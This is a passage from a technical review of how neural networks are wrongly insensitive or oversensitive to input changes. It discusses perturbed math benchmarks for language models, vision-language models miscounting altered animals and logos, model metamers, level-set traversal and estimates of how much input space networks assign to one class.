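*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, with as few edits as possible. Both variants have a different answer from the original, but the original method still works only on the simple one. The table shows results for five of the 18 models tested.

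| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Most models did almost as well on the simple variants as on the originals, so they must have recalculated the answers, because a remembered answer would be wrong on every simple variant. The drop in accuracy on the hard variants is harder to interpret, because those problems are more difficult and even a model that didn't rely on memorization would solve fewer of them.

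Huang and colleagues therefore looked at the mistakes. For most models, less than 10% of the errors on hard variants repeated the old answer. More often, the model applied the old method where it no longer worked, or treated a changed condition as if it were the original. From 20 errors examined by hand, they estimated that such habits caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Since o1-mini got 21.5% of the hard variants wrong, these habits would explain its failure on at most about 9% of the hard variants.

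In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, but with the second presenter in the middle. This happens in two of the six possible orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

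This is an invariance failure in a narrow sense, since the question changed and the model's answer did not, but it was inconsistent. In 20 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant right half of the time, so it could take account of the order and often did. Only 30% of its mistakes were invariance failures of this kind.

Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking them to solve the variant. This helped nearly all the models with the simple variants. With the hard ones, it corrected many mistakes but caused almost as many new ones, and most models gained less than five points. Because the prompt contained the old solution, the new mistakes did not depend on remembering it from training. A model seems able to apply a familiar method despite a changed condition, whether the method comes from training or from the prompt.

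All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how often the stronger models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models take an image and a text question, so researchers can test them for the same failure using pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and altered other logos, flags, chess positions and game boards. People checked the generated pictures and rejected any that were unclear.

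Vo and colleagues tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All five named what was shown and counted correctly on unaltered pictures, but their average accuracy on altered ones was 17.05%. When the pictures showed animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. Across all the altered pictures, 75.70% of answers were the ones they had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for a dog. Those answers made up roughly nine in ten of the errors, though questions with only two possible answers inflate that share.

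These are good candidates for invariance examples, because the extra leg changes the correct number and the models still give the old one. A model that ignored the legs would also answer "four" for an ordinary dog, so the perfect score on unaltered pictures does not prove that the models can count legs. But a model that merely counted badly would not give the usual number so often.

Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, nearly doubling it. With less to suggest a familiar object, the models could sometimes count the stripes or legs, which were still visible. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by two to six points. These results suggest that the models' learned associations compete with the visible details and usually determine the answer.

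The typo explanation is less convincing here than for programs. Someone who asks how many legs a dog has may want the usual number and regard a fifth leg as a flaw in the picture. But one version of the question was "Count the legs of this animal", which leaves little room for that. (The question "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" is more ambiguous, since a dog with an extra leg still belongs to a four-legged species.)

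Recall of familiar facts is a better explanation for the wrong answers about animals and logos, but it doesn't rule out excessive invariance. A model can get its answer from recall and also be excessively invariant, in that it fails to revise the answer when the picture contradicts it. Vo and colleagues also found this failure where there was no fact to recall. They drew new grids in which the number of circles or tally marks followed a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models often reported the number that the pattern implied instead of the number in the changed cell.

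On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, then fell as the chains grew even longer.

All five models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so these scores do not show how common the failure is now.

### The same answer from different representations

A model's internal activations can change even when its answer does not. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, compared the activations of vision-language models before and after edits meant to preserve the correct answer. They shifted, cropped, resized and rotated images, or wrote text across them. Their main tests used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about images.

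At least one of these edits changed the model's answer for 37.6% of the images. Text such as "Answer is X" was the most disruptive, changing the answer 19.2% of the time. These changed answers are sensitivity failures. The model should have kept its answer after such an edit, so the study is not direct evidence of excessive invariance.

A model's activations can move far while its answer usually stays the same. Wani and colleagues measured each shift as a percentage of the typical distance between two unrelated images. Moving the image sideways or vertically shifted the activations by 4.1%, while adding text shifted them by 77.7%. The second figure exaggerates the change in how the model represents the image, because it comes from activations for freely written answers and so includes changes in wording. It also averages over all the images, including those where the answer changed.

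Comparing activations from just before the model starts to answer avoids the problem of wording. The activations for the original and edited images had a cosine similarity of 0.99 when the image was shifted and 0.87 when text was added. The added text therefore clearly changed the model's internal state, although the answer stayed the same about four times out of five. Larger models did not reliably change their answers less often. The 4-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the 2-billion-parameter version on unedited images, but added text changed its answers more often, 27.0% of the time.

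The same measurement could help explain the five-legged animals. If the extra leg hardly altered the activations, the model would have lost the information before it began to answer, as in the feature adversaries and metamers of image classifiers. If the activations did reflect the leg, the error would come from how the model turns them into an answer. Wani and colleagues did not use edits that change the correct answer, so their results leave both possibilities open.

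## 2023–2026: how much of input space a network assigns to one class

Researchers can test what information a network has discarded by a given layer by searching for other images that produce the same activations there, then asking people what they see. They have since extended such searches from single images to whole regions of input space, to estimate how much of it a network labels "cat" or "truck". These estimates are relevant to both excessive invariance and sensitivity, because a class region that includes far too many inputs may also lie close to photographs of other classes.

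### Images with matching activations

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from white noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. They accepted the generated image only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of two random training images match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Starting from white noise doesn't bias the result toward any object, whereas feature adversaries start from a second photograph and metameric sampling borrows features from one, so their results tend to look like that photograph.

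About 20 people in each experiment chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. For ten standard ImageNet networks, people classified metamers less accurately at each later stage and were close to guessing at the last stages, where many metamers look like noise. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the photographs. Two networks that recognize spoken words gave similar results, with late-layer metamers that sound like noise.

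Training without labels did not solve the problem, and neither did training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training made the metamers of vision networks significantly more recognizable, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognized late-layer metamers from every network tested much less often than photographs.

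Adversarial training seems to make a network's metamers more recognizable to people through something other than robustness itself. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognizability correlated at 0.73, but mainly because adversarially trained networks did better on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet people recognized the metamers of one much more often, mostly at its middle layers.

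This makes sense if robustness and recognizable metamers are separate requirements. A robust network gives the same label to every image that looks to people like the original photograph. Its metamers are recognizable only if every image with the same activations as the photograph looks to people like the same kind of object. A network can meet either requirement without the other.

Other networks also failed to recognize most late-layer metamers of a standard network. Across 219 layers of vision networks, people were best at recognizing the metamers that other networks recognized. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of a network's invariance is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Its search could produce recognizable images even for late layers when it matched the activations of several networks,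 switching between them every few steps.

The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized the resulting images far more often than metamers made with gradients, although the gradient-free images were farther from the original photograph. Unrecognizable metamers therefore show that many noise-like images match a photograph's activations, but not what fraction of all matching images are noise-like. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample the matching images evenly.

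### Paths of constant confidence

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for routes between such images. Starting from a photograph of a goose, they moved towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. Each step of their method, Level Set Traversal, works as follows:

1. Calculate Δ, the difference between the terrier and the current image, and g, the gradient of the loss for "goose".
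2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, leaving Δ − g(g·Δ)/‖g‖². A small move in this direction barely changes the confidence.
3. Move 1% of this remaining distance, then change each pixel value by up to 0.002 to raise the confidence again.
4. Stop if the confidence is more than 20 points below its starting value.

This method moves at right angles to the gradient, whereas an ordinary attack moves along it. After 400 steps, the image looked almost identical to the terrier, but a standard ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with very high confidence. The method worked on nearly any pair of photographs. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the goose to the final image, although the method did not require this.

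The table gives averages for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. DeiT-S is a vision transformer. The triangle columns cover blends of the starting photograph with two of its final images. The last column is the root-mean-square difference between the final image and its target, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network | Confidence at start | Along straight lines | Over triangles | Difference from target |
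|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99% | 96% | 56% | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 88% | 93% | 83% | 0.029 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 85% | 94% | 68% | 0.011 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 76% | 73% | 59% | 0.046 |

The final image is an invariance example for the goose and, like a feature adversary, a sensitivity example for the terrier photograph it resembles. Adversarial training reduced this sensitivity, since the final images had to differ from their targets by about four times as much as without it.

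The triangle results suggest the opposite. Balasubramanian and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive far beyond the norm ball used in training. The ResNet-50 results fit this, as do those for CIFAR-10, where three robust networks were more confident over the triangles (79% to 89%) than on the starting photographs (63% to 75%). DeiT-S does not clearly fit, because its confidence fell by about a tenth both on the starting photographs and over the triangles. Many points in a triangle look like two or three photographs overlaid and have no clear true label, so high confidence there isn't always a mistake about the object shown.

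Like metamers, large sets of inputs with the same confidence are not a fault in themselves. For any smooth function of 150,528 pixel values, the inputs that give a particular output normally form a surface of 150,527 dimensions. Balasubramanian and colleagues accept this, and base their case on the surface reaching images of every other class.

Connectedness may not be a fault either. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) joined pairs of images with the same prediction by bending the straight line between them around its point of highest loss. One bend was usually enough to join two real photographs, but joining a photograph to an adversarial image took more. They also found such paths in untrained networks, and conjectured that the paths are a general effect of high dimension. The path from goose to terrier may therefore be weaker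 evidence of what the network has learned than the two images at its ends.

### The perceptual manifold

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole region. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as

{ x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the network's confidence in class c. To draw a sample, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it in small steps that raise the confidence, setting any pixel value that goes below 0 or above 1 back to the limit. They stop as soon as the confidence passes 90%. They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways.

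The first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their main directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

The ratio is 1 if all the variance is in one direction and D if it is equal in all D directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2.

The second estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest one. In high dimensions the two distances are almost equal. The median ratio should be 1.41 in two dimensions, for example, but only 1.035 in 20. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension, so its results for networks are lower limits.

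The table gives participation ratios. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| Network | Pixel values | Perceptual manifold | Natural images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
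| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) independently supports the low figures for natural images, estimating that ImageNet as a whole has between 26 and 43 dimensions.

For CLIP, the manifold consists of images whose similarity to a caption is at least 0.6. Captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" gave about the same dimension as the meaningless "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and the samples for both looked like noise. Photographs reach only about 0.3 with a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", so the 0.6 threshold is very strict and excludes ordinary photographs of cats. The manifold therefore contains only images that CLIP scores above those photographs, not everything it would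 classify as a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples looked like noise. In another network with 71% robust accuracy, samples of horses, dogs and deer were recognizable, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

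### Why a large region would be a close one

Salvatore and colleagues use these regions to connect excessive invariance to sensitivity. An ordinary network confidently labels as "cat" vast numbers of images that no person would. A region that fills so much of the space must also pass close to photographs of dogs and aeroplanes, so a small change can move one of those photographs into it. Excessive invariance, in the broad sense of accepting far too many inputs as cats, would then cause sensitivity.

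The mismatch between networks and people is called exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. Doubling the width of a 20-dimensional cube increases its volume about a million times. For a cube of 3,060 dimensions, the factor has more than 900 digits. The concentration results of 2018 also explained adversarial vulnerability by high dimension, but mainly that of the images, which a designer can't easily change, whereas training can change the dimension of a perceptual manifold.

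A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose the region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred on a random point in the cube of all images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the region is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. A random pixel value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two of them has a variance of 1/6, and each of the D − d missing directions adds that much. On CIFAR-10, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. For comparison, two random images are at an average squared distance of 512.

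The second term measures how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions. Salvatore and colleagues ran a simulation with half-axes between 6 and 30, for which R is about 19.3. At the full 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but they report about 50. The two differ because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, whereas a random image extends furthest beyond the ellipsoid along its shortest axes. A calculation for the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, in agreement with the simulation.

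At full dimension, the distance depends entirely on the region's size. A ball of radius 1 also has 3,072 dimensions, but the formula puts it at a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, nearly as far away as a single point. The model also places the region too far away to explain real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a distance of at most 1.74.

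In the real networks, the squared distance from noise to the nearest image found in the region ranged from about 600 for the lowest dimensions to almost zero for the highest. This matches the prediction, but the 18 networks also differ in training and confidence.

Adversarial training may enlarge the class region near the training images while shrinking it elsewhere, by lowering the network's confidence on noise. This would explain the apparent contradiction between the trend and the MNIST results, where networks trained to be less sensitive became more invariant. The MNIST invariance examples are legible digits near training images, while samples from a perceptual manifold mostly look like noise and lie far from any photograph.

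### What the dimension estimates measure

Starting the search from noise has a large effect on the estimates. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to the maximum. With N samples in D dimensions, the ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). For a million noise samples, with no network involved, that is about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's input size and 130,800 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks.

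The likely reason is that a tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network classify noise as a cat, so the search ends close to where it began and the samples keep the dimension of the noise. The estimate is still informative, because it means that the region comes close to practically every noise image, but this is a fact about distance. Part of the correlation between dimension and distance is therefore built into the method, since a short search necessarily leaves the dimension high.

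Salvatore and colleagues ran several checks:

- They repeated the distance measurements for trucks, starting from natural photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks.
- They varied the number of samples. On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off near a million. The neighbour estimate kept rising, but the order of the networks stayed the same.
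- They compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those of natural images. Even for the most robust networks, the match was only slightly better than chance.

The first check answers the objection that distances measured from noise are uninformative about photographs. It does not test the dimension estimates, which all come from searches that started with noise.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), used another method. It drew a random flat slice of input space through a training image of a different class, then searched only within that slice for an image that the network gave the target class. Two lines in ordinary space usually miss each other, but a line and a plane usually meet, because their dimensions add up to three. Similarly, if slices of dimension d are just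 large enough to meet the class region reliably, the region's effective dimension is about D − d, where D is the dimension of the input space. For well-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the effective dimension was over 3,000 out of 3,072.

High dimension is therefore not just a result of starting from noise. But this measure also depends on distance, because a region close to the starting image is easier to hit. The study also found the opposite trend for robustness to random noise, blur and other corruptions. Ordinary networks that coped better with these corruptions had higher-dimensional regions, as did networks trained on more images. Training on random labels lowered the dimension.

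Both trends can be right. A network that recognizes cats in fog and in blurred pictures has to include more images in its "cat" region, and people do the same. The study shows that a smaller region is not always better, but the 2022 networks had no adversarial training, so the results don't show how dimension relates to robustness against attacks.

The two studies also disagree about natural images. Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 260 for a CIFAR-10 class, while the 2026 paper reports about 10. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images. The lower figure is more plausible, because Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions contain 90% of the variance, so the ratio defined above can't exceed 98/0.9², or about 121.

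#### The confidence threshold

The 90% threshold also affects networks differently, because robust networks are usually less confident than that. Their perceptual manifolds therefore probably leave out most of the test images they classify correctly. For two of the robust networks, the search failed to reach the threshold for one class.

Multiplying all the logits of a robust network by ten would leave every label and the robust accuracy unchanged, but it would raise the confidence in each predicted label. The set of images classified with more than 90% confidence would grow, searches from noise would end sooner, and the measured dimension would probably rise. Some of the trend across the 18 networks may therefore reflect differences in confidence rather than robustness.

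### How large the human region is

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that it uses natural photographs to stand for everything people would recognize. People still recognize a cat in a photograph with slight noise added, and that noise can vary in every direction. The set of images that people call cats therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, just like the set that a network calls cats.

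However, slight noise would barely change the participation ratio. If the natural images of a class have a ratio of 10, adding noise with 4% of their variance raises it only to 10.8. Noise with as much variance as the images themselves would raise it to about 40. Leaving out noisy photographs therefore explains little of the gap between 10 and 3,060. But people also recognize drawings, silhouettes and cats in strange colours or on any background, and nobody has sampled the full range of such images.

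The images that people assign to a class also lie closer to unrelated images than the low dimension of natural photographs would suggest. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust networks to alter ImageNet photographs by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30, or about 20/255 per pixel value on average. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. When they altered photographs to resemble a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When they started from uniform noise instead, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although some of those pictures were not convincing.

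A distance of 30 is still ten times the limit used to train the most effective of these networks, and ordinary networks fail at much smaller distances. A forced choice is also weaker evidence than 90% confidence. But two random noise images of this size are about 158 apart, so by that standard the human regions are also close to arbitrary images, and the difference between people and networks may be one of degree.

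### Whether robustness requires a smaller region

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that no network can become robust until its perceptual manifolds are as low-dimensional as people's. The correlation supports this as a description of networks trained by current methods, but robustness doesn't logically require low-dimensional manifolds. The classifier of Yang and colleagues, which picks the class with the nearest member, is robust when the classes are far enough apart, yet it assigns every input to a class, even noise. If it also reported high confidence everywhere except near the boundaries, each class region could have close to the full 3,072 dimensions without coming near the photographs of any other class.

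Such a classifier would still label noise "cat" with high confidence, so it would have the broad kind of excessive invariance without the sensitivity. An attack on a photograph depends only on the boundary near that photograph, and the size of a class's region does not determine where that boundary lies.
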